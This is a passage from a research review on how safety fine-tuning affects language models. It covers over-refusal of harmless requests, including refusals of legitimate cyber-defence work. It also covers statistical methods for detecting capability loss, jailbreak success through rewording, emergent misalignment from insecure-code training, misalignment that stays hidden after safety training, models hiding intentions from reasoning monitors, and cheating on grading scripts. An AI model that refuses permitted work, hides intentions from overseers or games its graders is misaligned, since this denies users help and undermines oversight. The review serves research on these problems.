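In Llama 2, the gradients from harmful examples resembled one another, so their effects added up. They also aligned better with g_refuse than with g_help, which makes the expression positive. The gradients from harmless examples varied more in direction. Correct labels on the look-alikes therefore have to counteract a consistent push toward refusal.

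### Why a smaller dose need not help

If too much safety training alone caused over-refusal, less training should reduce it. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on either a full safety dataset or ten examples from that dataset, then tested the model on XSTest.

| Dataset | Examples | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 49.8% |
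| | 10 | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 49.2% |
| | 10 | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 81.2% |
| | 10 | 43.8% |

With DirectRefusal, cutting the dose by 99% made no detectable difference, since two points is well within the margin of error on 250 prompts. With the other two datasets, the smaller dose made over-refusal worse. (Several of the percentages correspond to half a prompt, presumably because partial refusals earned half a mark.)

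Xie and colleagues attribute the R1-ACT result to the mix of examples. The full dataset includes harmless requests, each paired with reasoning that the instruction is not harmful, followed by an answer. Their ten examples were all harmful requests, so the same reasoning template always ended in refusal. The explanation is plausible, but the two runs also differed in size, and another ten examples might have given a different result. Training on five harmful and five harmless examples, with several random draws, would separate the effects of mix and size.

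The amount of safety training still matters at the very beginning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked models during training and found that they began refusing more harmful prompts and more harmless prompts that resemble them at the same time. Ten examples, which Xie and colleagues' model saw five times each, may be enough to produce most of that rise. After that, harmless examples can teach the model which prompts it shouldn't refuse.

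A developer also can't infer over-refusal from a loss of reasoning, or the reverse. Training on the full DirectRefusal and R1-ACT datasets gave the model almost equally poor reasoning scores, but it answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts after R1-ACT, compared with 50% after DirectRefusal.

Newer methods train models on the contrast between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Sun and colleagues reward a model for running the same safety check on the harmless requests and judging them safe. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) strengthens safety by spreading it more widely through the model. Over-refusal rose slightly in one small Gemma model and stayed the same or fell in the others.

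### Cyber defenders who ask about attacks

XSTest's prompts are short and artificial. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 2,390 requests from a real competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%.

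The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer harder to break into), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they contain different requests, so some of the gap may come from what the students wanted rather than the words they used.

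Students who claimed to have permission were refused more often. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" and 11.6% for those without one. When the researchers had a language model remove those phrases, the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the phrases themselves led to refusals, because it compares the same tasks, but the rewriting sometimes changed more than it should have. For example, it changed "to train our cyber athletes" to "to enhance our skills". The 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack word and a claim of permission is much weaker evidence, because the other published rates imply that only about ten requests had both.

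The count of refusals is also too high. A program counted any reply containing certain phrases as a refusal, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a good answer about malware. In a check of 200 replies, the program classed 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classed 35% as refusals. The error probably inflates the figure for malware analysis more than the one for logs. Campbell's summary for Scale, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's figure also includes vague or deflecting answers.

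Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. A predictor using numerical summaries of each request's meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. A predictor using only attack words and claims of permission did so 57% of the time, barely better than chance. This fits the account in which refusal spreads between prompts that the model represents as similar, and is evidence against the idea that models simply react to forbidden words.

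The study has no reference model, so it can't show how many of these refusals came from safety fine-tuning. Some of the requests are also dual-use. One student wanted a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network, and a model couldn't confirm that the network belonged to a competition. Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes that give verified security professionals access to models with fewer automatic refusals. But professionals complain that the same request can still get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to InternetUA's *ШІ все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026).

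Newer models rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests. On Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of them and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*. In security-related coding tests, however, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Many current refusals come from separate filters, which don't change the model's weights and so can't remove any of its abilities. Anthropic accepts, as a safety margin, that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless security work. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card* explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model without those filters. Anyone with access to both could send them the same harmless requests and measure how many refusals come from the filters and how many from the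 model's training.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's safe-completions method casts doubt on the idea that making a model safer must make it less helpful. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of refusal training with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The reasoning model o3 answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more sinister. Its response depended on the asker's apparent intent, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

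In the new method, reinforcement learning scores the reply for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

The reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s). Suppose a fully detailed answer to a dual-use request has h = 1 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might have h = 0 and s = 1, for a reward of 0. General guidance with safe alternatives, at h = 0.6 and s = 1, receives 0.6. For a harmless request, a full answer receives 1 and a refusal still receives close to 0, so the reward directly discourages over-refusal.

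Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with crime. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use requests and more than a point higher on malicious ones. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%.

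So refusal training was not the best available trade-off, since another method gave more help at about the same level of safety. But both models had safety training, and without a reference model we can't tell how much helpfulness either had lost. The scale also favours the new method, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives can score 3. The largest gain was therefore in politer and more informative replies to people with bad intentions, and the smallest was for people with harmless requests, whom over-refusal hurts.

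Some legitimate users get less help than before. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, left out the numbers that o3 had given for the firework question and suggested that the user consult the manufacturer's data. A licensed technician might find that reply safer but less useful.

### The closest medical parallel

Over-refusal resembles autoimmunity more than immunosuppression, because the model responds too much. The closest counterpart is a T cell that learned to fight a virus and also attacks a transplanted organ, because the donor's HLA proteins happen to resemble a fragment of the virus. A model makes a similar error when it has learned to refuse questions about killing people and also refuses one about killing a Python process.

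The evidence on remedies supports this reading. Cutting the number of safety examples from 1,000 to ten didn't reduce over-refusal, but adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones did, as did more specific explanations. Models also often seem able to answer the requests they refuse, since some of these requests succeed when reworded. The parallel is weaker when models refuse requests that don't resemble anything harmful, as they did with the mathematics problems.

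Doctors often treat autoimmune disease with immunosuppressants, which weaken the whole immune system. Uncensoring a model has a similar effect. The uncensored Llama refused only 5% of everyday requests, but it also answered 86% of harmful ones. Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is more like desensitisation for an allergy, in which doctors expose the patient to gradually larger amounts of pollen until the immune system tolerates it, while still responding to germs as before.

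## How small a loss can be detected

The analogy's fourth premise is that researchers can measure the harm and attribute it to safety fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues tested each model before and after safety fine-tuning, but reported a single score for each version and no error bars. Such omissions are common. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

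### Chance in the choice of questions

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its authors could have written, and a model might do a little better or worse on another sample. If it answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On GPQA, s1.1-32B answered 116 of 198 questions correctly before safety fine-tuning and 102 after training on SafeChain. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

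SE_diff = √(SE_ref² + SE_safe²) ≈ 5.0 points

The fall of 14 questions, or 7.1 points, is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. The same calculation for all of Huang and colleagues' tests of this model gives:

| Test | Questions | Correct before | Correct after SafeChain | Fall in standard errors | Correct after DirectRefusal | Fall in standard errors |
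|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 198 | 116 | 102 | 1.4 | 70 | 4.8 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 458 | 437 | 2.2 | 244 | 16.7 |

Chance in the choice of questions can't explain the damage from DirectRefusal. The evidence that SafeChain causes damage is weaker, since only the drop on MATH500 is statistically significant by itself.

Combining the tests makes a loss easier to detect, but how much easier depends on how they are weighted. Huang and colleagues average the three percentages, which gives one AIME24 problem as much weight as about 17 MATH500 problems. That average fell by 7.1 points, which is only 1.6 times its standard error of 4.5. If all 728 questions count equally, the model gave 38 fewer correct answers, a fall of 2.7 standard errors. SafeChain probably reduced accuracy on this mix of questions, by between 1 and 9 points.

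The results for the other two reasoning models are less certain. After SafeChain training, DeepSeek32B answered two fewer GPQA questions correctly and LIMO32B answered 16 fewer. The two drops differ by only one standard error, so chance may account for the difference, without Huang and colleagues' explanation that the data was more familiar to DeepSeek32B.

### Comparing the models question by question

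These calculations treat the two scores as independent, although both versions answered the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this to detect small losses in models that developers have compressed to run more cheaply. They count b, the questions that only the original model got right, and c, the questions that only the changed model got right. The fall in accuracy is (b − c)/n. If the two models are really equally good, its standard error is about

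√(b + c) / n

Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, carry no information about which is better.

For SafeChain on GPQA, b − c is 14, but Huang and colleagues don't report b and c separately. If the model lost 27 questions and gained 13, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. If it lost 56 and gained 42, roughly what independent answers would produce, the figure is about 19%. The published scores fit both cases, so they can't show whether the loss is significant. The three-question fall on AIME24 can't be significant, because even if the model lost three problems and gained none, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

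A model's marks can change between runs even when the model stays the same. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, and rounding errors changed 1.3% of its marks. With different hardware or software, 2.4–2.8% changed. Gains and losses nearly cancelled, so the test correctly found no loss. Reasoning models write much longer answers, which give small errors more chance to grow. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which such models' accuracy varied by up to 9% between runs that should have been equivalent.

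A developer can check for measurement error by testing the reference model against itself, since any difference found must be an error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. It also cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If they are half the correct size, a fall reported as two standard errors is really one.

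### The number of questions a one-point loss requires

A developer can work out the necessary size of a test in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that reduces, when each model answers each question once, to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

δ is the loss to detect, and V is the variance of the difference in marks on a single question. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real loss of size δ four times in five.

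Suppose a developer wants to detect a one-point loss, so δ is 0.01. If the two models answer separate samples of questions and each gets about half right, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and each model needs about 39,200 questions. If they answer the same questions and their marks differ on 10% of them, V is about 0.10, and 7,800 questions are enough.

Kübler and colleagues give the 10% figure as typical for compressed models, but safety fine-tuning may change more answers than that. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between different models on a public leaderboard. Using the same questions for both models reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15, rather than five. At 50% accuracy, that means about 18,300 questions. A lightly safety-tuned model probably falls between the two cases, since it resembles its reference model more than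 a competitor's model.

The same formula gives the smallest loss that each benchmark can detect with 80% power:

| Test | Questions | Separate samples, 50% accuracy | Same questions, 10% of marks differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 36 points | none |
| GPQA | 198 | 14 points | 6.3 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |

Of these four, only MMLU-Pro can reliably detect a one-point loss, and only if the developer compares the answers question by question.

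Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 if both models answer every question ten times. Unlimited repetition would only reduce it to 6.6 points on the same assumptions, because 198 questions are still a small sample. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random for this purpose, since that changes the behaviour under test.

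Related questions have the opposite effect. The reading test DROP has several questions on each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of the MMLU-Pro leaderboard were too small for the test to resolve reliably. The number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions in the same subject.

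With enough questions, researchers can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions and found a fall of 0.8 points, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tests. They also say they can confidently detect a fall of 0.3 points, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a 70-billion-parameter model tested on 20,282 questions, where three statistical tests put the probability of chance producing such a fall at 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. Because they tested more than a dozen variants, chance could easily produce one result like this.

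Finding no significant loss doesn't show that there was none. Suppose the reference model and the safety-tuned model get the same score, but on 10% of questions one is right and the other wrong. The 95% interval would include losses of up to 4.4 points on GPQA and about 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro. To show that safety fine-tuning is harmless, a developer has to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and then rule it out, as the TTVguideIT trial did for virus-guided dosing.

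### Repeating the training

Testing a model on more questions can't remove the chance variation in training. A random seed (the number that starts a computer's random number generator) determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any added weights, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to improve a model's reasoning in Greek and built five more training datasets to fix what they thought was a data problem. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and about twice the sampling error they had expected from a 1,000-question test.

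The low score was partly due to formatting errors. That model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so it may still have some of the ability it appeared to lose. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often training goes wrong like this.

The standard deviation of the three scores was 4.4 points. If s1.1-32B varied as much between runs, the fall on GPQA after SafeChain would be 1.1 standard errors instead of 1.4, and the fall after DirectRefusal would be 3.5 instead of 4.8. The damage from DirectRefusal would still be clear, but detecting a one-point effect with 80% power would be impractical, because it would take about 300 training runs for each of the two datasets being compared.

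That may be too pessimistic for safety fine-tuning, which usually uses far less data than the Greek training did. But two of Xie and colleagues' runs on 600 examples differed by nearly 13 points, a gap that remains unexplained, which suggests that the variation can be large there too. Huang and colleagues could have repeated each of their short runs on s1.1-32B ten times in a few hours.

Repeating a long run on a large model takes much more compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few saved copies of the model from a single run instead. This takes little extra compute, but all those copies share one seed, so the method could miss an occasional bad run like the Greek one.

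Safety scores also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on the same ordinary data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A trade-off curve drawn from single runs is therefore uncertain on both axes.

### A control run on harmless data

Even a large and repeatable loss might come from fine-tuning in general. To find the part due to the safety content, a developer subtracts the loss of a control copy trained on the same amount of harmless data:

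(S_ref − S_safe) − (S_ref − S_control) = S_control − S_safe

Suppose the reference model scores 63%, the control 50% and the safety-tuned model 32%. Of the 31 points lost, 13 would have been lost without the safety content, and 18 come from it. Huang and colleagues report no such control, so we can't divide the losses they measured this way.

The format of the control data matters especially for reasoning models. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning section. The models quickly began to skip reasoning, although nothing in the data was about safety. In several cases they remained accurate whenever they did reason, so the main change was that they reasoned less often.

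Training on DirectRefusal's one-line thoughts could do the same kind of damage. A fair control would be a dataset of 1,000 harmless requests, each followed by an equally short thought and a helpful answer. If training on that data also halved the MATH500 score, the drop would come from the short thoughts rather than the refusals.

Training on harmless data usually has almost no effect on behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies how training on narrow bad examples makes models misbehave more widely. Nearly every harmful dataset in it has a control with the same prompts and format but different answers. All the controls except one shifted the measured behaviour by 0.09 or less. The exception, a 14-billion-weight Ministral model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, which is more than the average shift from the harmful datasets. A developer therefore has to run the control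 rather than assume its result. This design is also hard to copy for refusals. The natural alternative to refusing a harmful request is to answer it, so the control needs different prompts.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-weight Qwen base model on the same 60,000 ordinary examples. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other, the control, received 20,000 more ordinary ones. A language model judged which copy replied more helpfully to sensitive-sounding but harmless prompts. It preferred the control 57.9% of the time in English and an average of 41.6% of the time in four other languages. The difference might be because English safety data has less effect on replies in other languages.

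The English result is evidence that the safety content itself made replies less helpful on such prompts. Yoon and colleagues judged helpfulness, not accuracy on hard problems, so the result doesn't measure the safety tax. It also fits poorly with their main conclusion, that users of other languages lose more to safety than English speakers do. They describe the reversed pattern as specific to the Qwen3 models.

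Reinforcement learning needs a different control, because the model generates its own training text. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared training on real rewards with training on random ones. Real rewards reduced the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards made no difference. A developer could test safety rewards the same way, to separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the extra training.

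### Abilities that nobody tested

An average can hide a serious loss in one subject. If a test covers 50 subjects equally and a model loses 20 points in one of them, its average falls by only 0.4 points.

If a developer tests each of the 50 subjects separately at the 5% level, two or three would show a significant change by chance. The developer can compensate by using the 0.1% level, but detecting a one-point loss would then take about 17,000 questions per subject, assuming that 10% of marks differ. Looking for five-point losses is more realistic and takes about 670 questions per subject, or 33,000 altogether. Kübler and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer questions to find damage confined to one area. They take the test with the largest fall, relative to its standard error, and calculate how often chance would produce a fall that large somewhere among all the tests.

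Other changes don't show up in accuracy. Before the Greek training, the models never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. Afterwards they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, while their accuracy barely changed. This was an improvement, but a harmful change could also leave accuracy almost the same.

Yoon and colleagues found a less obvious kind of harm. In their main experiment, they compared four large open models with copies from which they had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. On two of three sets of harmless prompts, the original models refused barely more often than the copies, but the judge still often preferred the copies' replies. When both replies answered the question, the judge usually chose one over the other because its information was more usable or complete. A developer who measured only accuracy and refusals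 would have missed this.

Outsiders can use this method on any model with public weights, without knowing how its developer trained it. But removing the refusal direction can only restore abilities that refusal was suppressing. If safety fine-tuning had destroyed some of a model's ability to answer chemistry questions, the altered copy would lack it too, and comparing the two would not reveal the loss.

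### What is known about production models

The best-known comparison for a commercial model is in the 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before and after training on human feedback, and the average score went from 73.7% to 74.0%. This is reassuring about exam knowledge, but most of that training was meant to make the model more useful, and the resulting gains could have hidden a loss from the safety part. The report also describes a loss that the average did not show. Before the training, the model's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, but afterwards it matched much less closely.

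*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that the effect of the training depended on model size. Small models did worse on many tests afterward. Models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better when the prompt had no examples, and about as well as before when it had some. Again, the training aimed at both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

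For *Tülu 3* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI repeated the supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model without the safety data, which made up about 12% of the examples. The safety score fell sharply, while the other scores moved by about two points or less, some up and some down. In this mixture, then, the safety data probably didn't lower the other scores much. The result can't rule out a loss of a point or two, because changing the random seed can easily produce a difference that size. The researchers also didn't replace the safety examples they removed, so the two runs differed in length.

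Recent system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, mostly don't measure how much ability a model loses through safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, compares the model with its predecessors. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 63.3%. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so a comparison like this can't show how much safety training weakened either of them.

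OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. The supporting evidence is a chart, and the accompanying text gives no refusal rates. OpenAI ran these tests without the separate filters that protect the public product, so the results describe the model itself. But a newer model can do better than an older one on both measures and still have lost something to its own safety training.

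A mistake in setting up a test can also distort a score. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results for this reason nearly three weeks after publishing the card.

Anthropic publishes refusal rates for ordinary harmless requests, but rates below 0.25%, like those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, take large tests to measure. If a model refuses none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, its true refusal rate on such prompts could still be as high as 1.2%. Anthropic's rates are for finished models, so they don't show how often the same model would have refused before safety fine-tuning.

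Outsiders can't supply the missing data for closed models. Yoon and colleagues point out that the safety recipes of released models are proprietary, and that their method needs access to the weights. To settle the matter for one model, a developer would have to publish the model's scores with and without the safety training, its marks on each test question, and the variation between repeated runs.

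Even the developer may not have a suitable reference model, because safety training isn't always a separate last step, as it was in Huang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ran from choosing pretraining data to grading answers during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way has no saved copy that is complete except for safety training. To get one, OpenAI would have to train the model again without the safety measures, which would be extremely expensive and produce a dangerous model.

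A developer could run the experiment on a smaller model instead, as *Tülu 3* did. But if Bai and colleagues' finding about size still holds, a small model would lose more than a large one, and the result would overstate the harm to the model that people use.

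## Are there counterparts to infection and cancer?

Weakened T cells leave transplant patients open to infection and allow some cancers to grow. Safety fine-tuning could open a model to new harms in two corresponding ways:

- **The infection version:** safety fine-tuning makes a model easier for someone outside to turn to harm. For some realistic way of asking, the safety-tuned model gives more harmful answers than the reference model.
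- **The cancer version:** safety fine-tuning lets other misbehaviour grow inside the model, without an attacker and unseen by ordinary tests. For some misbehaviour that the training didn't target, the safety-tuned model's rate is higher than the reference model's.

Both versions compare a treated model with an untreated one. If a safety-tuned model still misbehaves, the training may only have been incomplete, just as catching flu after a flu vaccination doesn't necessarily mean the vaccination left someone worse off.

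### Still vulnerable or more vulnerable?

Let H(M, a) be the percentage of harmful requests that model M answers harmfully when someone asks in manner a. Tests of finished models often find that

H(safe, attack) > H(safe, plain request)

This shows that the safety-tuned model is still vulnerable. The infection version requires a different result:

H(safe, attack) > H(reference, attack)

The forum writer who compared safety training to immunosuppression relied on a weaker kind of evidence, such as the frequent success of rephrased requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that a small Qwen2.5 model complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original form and 91.5% in the most effective of 20 rewordings. For the newer Qwen3 models, the most effective rewording succeeded more than 92% of the time. These figures exaggerate the everyday risk because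 they describe only the most effective rewording, but they show how much refusal depends on wording. Without the same test on copies that had no safety training, we can't tell whether the training helped, did harm or made no difference.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) give an early theoretical version of the infection claim in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove, within their framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and that longer prompts can make it more likely. This holds whether or not the model has had safety training, but they also suggest that learning from human feedback itself makes models easier to prompt into unwanted behaviour.

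A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Treat the model as a mixture of a good component and a bad one, with a starting probability α for the bad one. Suppose that each sentence of a hostile prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by k. The number of sentences that makes the two components equally likely is

n = ln[(1 − α)/α] / ln k

If α is 0.2 and k is 1.5, n is about 3.4. If safety training lowers α to 0.02 but also makes the components more distinct, raising k to 4, n falls to about 2.8. The trained model would then misbehave much less on ordinary requests but be easier to attack. If k rose only to 2, however, n would be 5.6 and the trained model would be harder to attack. Theory allows either result, so experiments are needed to determine which occurs.

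### Treated models usually comply less

The Olmo 3 models allow a comparison with a model that had no fine-tuning. Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench became much rarer after fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports a similar fall on AILuminate, another set of harmful requests, from 35.4% unsafe answers after pretraining to 9.8% for the finished chat model and 15.3% for the reasoning model. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so its rate may understate how often a skilled user could get harmful help from it.

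One Olmo version gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of SORRY-Bench requests after reinforcement learning on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the pretrained model. Further training can therefore make a model more compliant with harmful requests, but this training wasn't aimed at safety.

The same paper also describes an attempt to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. At each step, the method made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored their answers to 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, and moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored better. It also pulled the weights back towards their starting values. The model received extra safety instructions during training but not in the final test.

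The rate of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%, which chance could explain. The researchers trained each version only once, and the same language model judged the answers in training and testing. Still, treatment made this model safer on plain requests, with almost no measured loss of accuracy on the mathematics problems.

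*Addition by Subtraction* provides better evidence about attacks. Earlier research had found that refusal often depends on a small share of a model's components, which makes it fragile. The paper's method gradually switches those components off while training the model to refuse, so the rest of the model has to learn to refuse as well. It then restores them at the end. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across ten kinds of rewording, none of which appeared in training.

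| Model | Before | After | Change on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6% | 13.2% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3% | 17.8% | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1% | 33.0% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8% | 27.2% | +0.7 |

All four models had already had safety training when the first column was measured, so the comparison shows the effect of adding more. The extra training made every model harder to attack. Scores also rose by 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

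Even the ordinary form of this training, with nothing switched off, made Gemma more resistant to one attack on its internal components. The average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.71 for the original model to 0.52 with ordinary training and 0.23 with the full method. Four passes over the data gave a score of 0.32, worse than the standard run but still far below the original. If safety training generally weakened a model's resistance, these scores should have risen.

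The comparison with infection is difficult because tacrolimus weakens a defence the patient had before treatment, whereas a freshly pretrained model has little tendency to refuse, so safety training has little to weaken. An attacker who disables a safety-tuned model's refusals mostly undoes that training. The hypothesis is more plausible when developers train an already safe model to correct some other fault, because that model has a defence to lose.

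### Emergent misalignment starts with bad data

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and tests several remedies.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

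A local fault spreads through the model's behaviour like cancer, but the control experiments point to what the examples taught the model about how an assistant behaves as the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't become broadly misaligned. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, at least on the standard questions. Nobody had suppressed a defence that was holding the misbehaviour back, so the medical counterpart is exposure to a carcinogen rather than a weakened immune system.

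Training data that looks harmless can also cause some emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found this after training a model to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training it to express popular ones. These results support one premise of the cancer version of the analogy, that narrow training can have broad effects. They don't show that training a model to refuse harmful requests has such effects.

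### Treatments that leave a hidden fault

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether harmless data could prevent or fix the problem. They either mixed ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure code or trained the model on them afterwards. They then asked the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
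|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

A developer who tested only with the ordinary prompts would have judged all three models almost completely aligned. The last model's TruthfulQA score hadn't meaningfully dropped either. But later training on conversations also reduced misbehaviour with the coding prompt, so the fault shrank to a small remnant instead of growing.

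Anthropic researchers found that more misalignment remained after safety training in a more realistic setting, as Dubiński and colleagues recount. The Anthropic team gave safety training based on chat conversations to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Developers who penalise a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning can also teach it to hide those intentions and keep misbehaving.

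Hidden misbehaviour is dangerous because developers may release a model they wrongly believe is safe. But the cancer version of the analogy holds only if the treatment also makes misbehaviour more common than it was before. Averaged over all the questions, adding harmless data to the insecure code made misaligned answers less common. On some questions, however, they were most common at an intermediate mixture of the two, and repeated training runs indicated that this wasn't just chance.

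### When clean data strengthens the fault

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of harmless data making a hidden fault worse. Their bad examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were an untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, given the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Each training set had 970 examples.

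After training on the bad examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions when the cheating instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When the researchers replaced four-fifths of the bad examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. The same model's rate was 4.5% under the ordinary instruction, so a normal test would have missed the increase.

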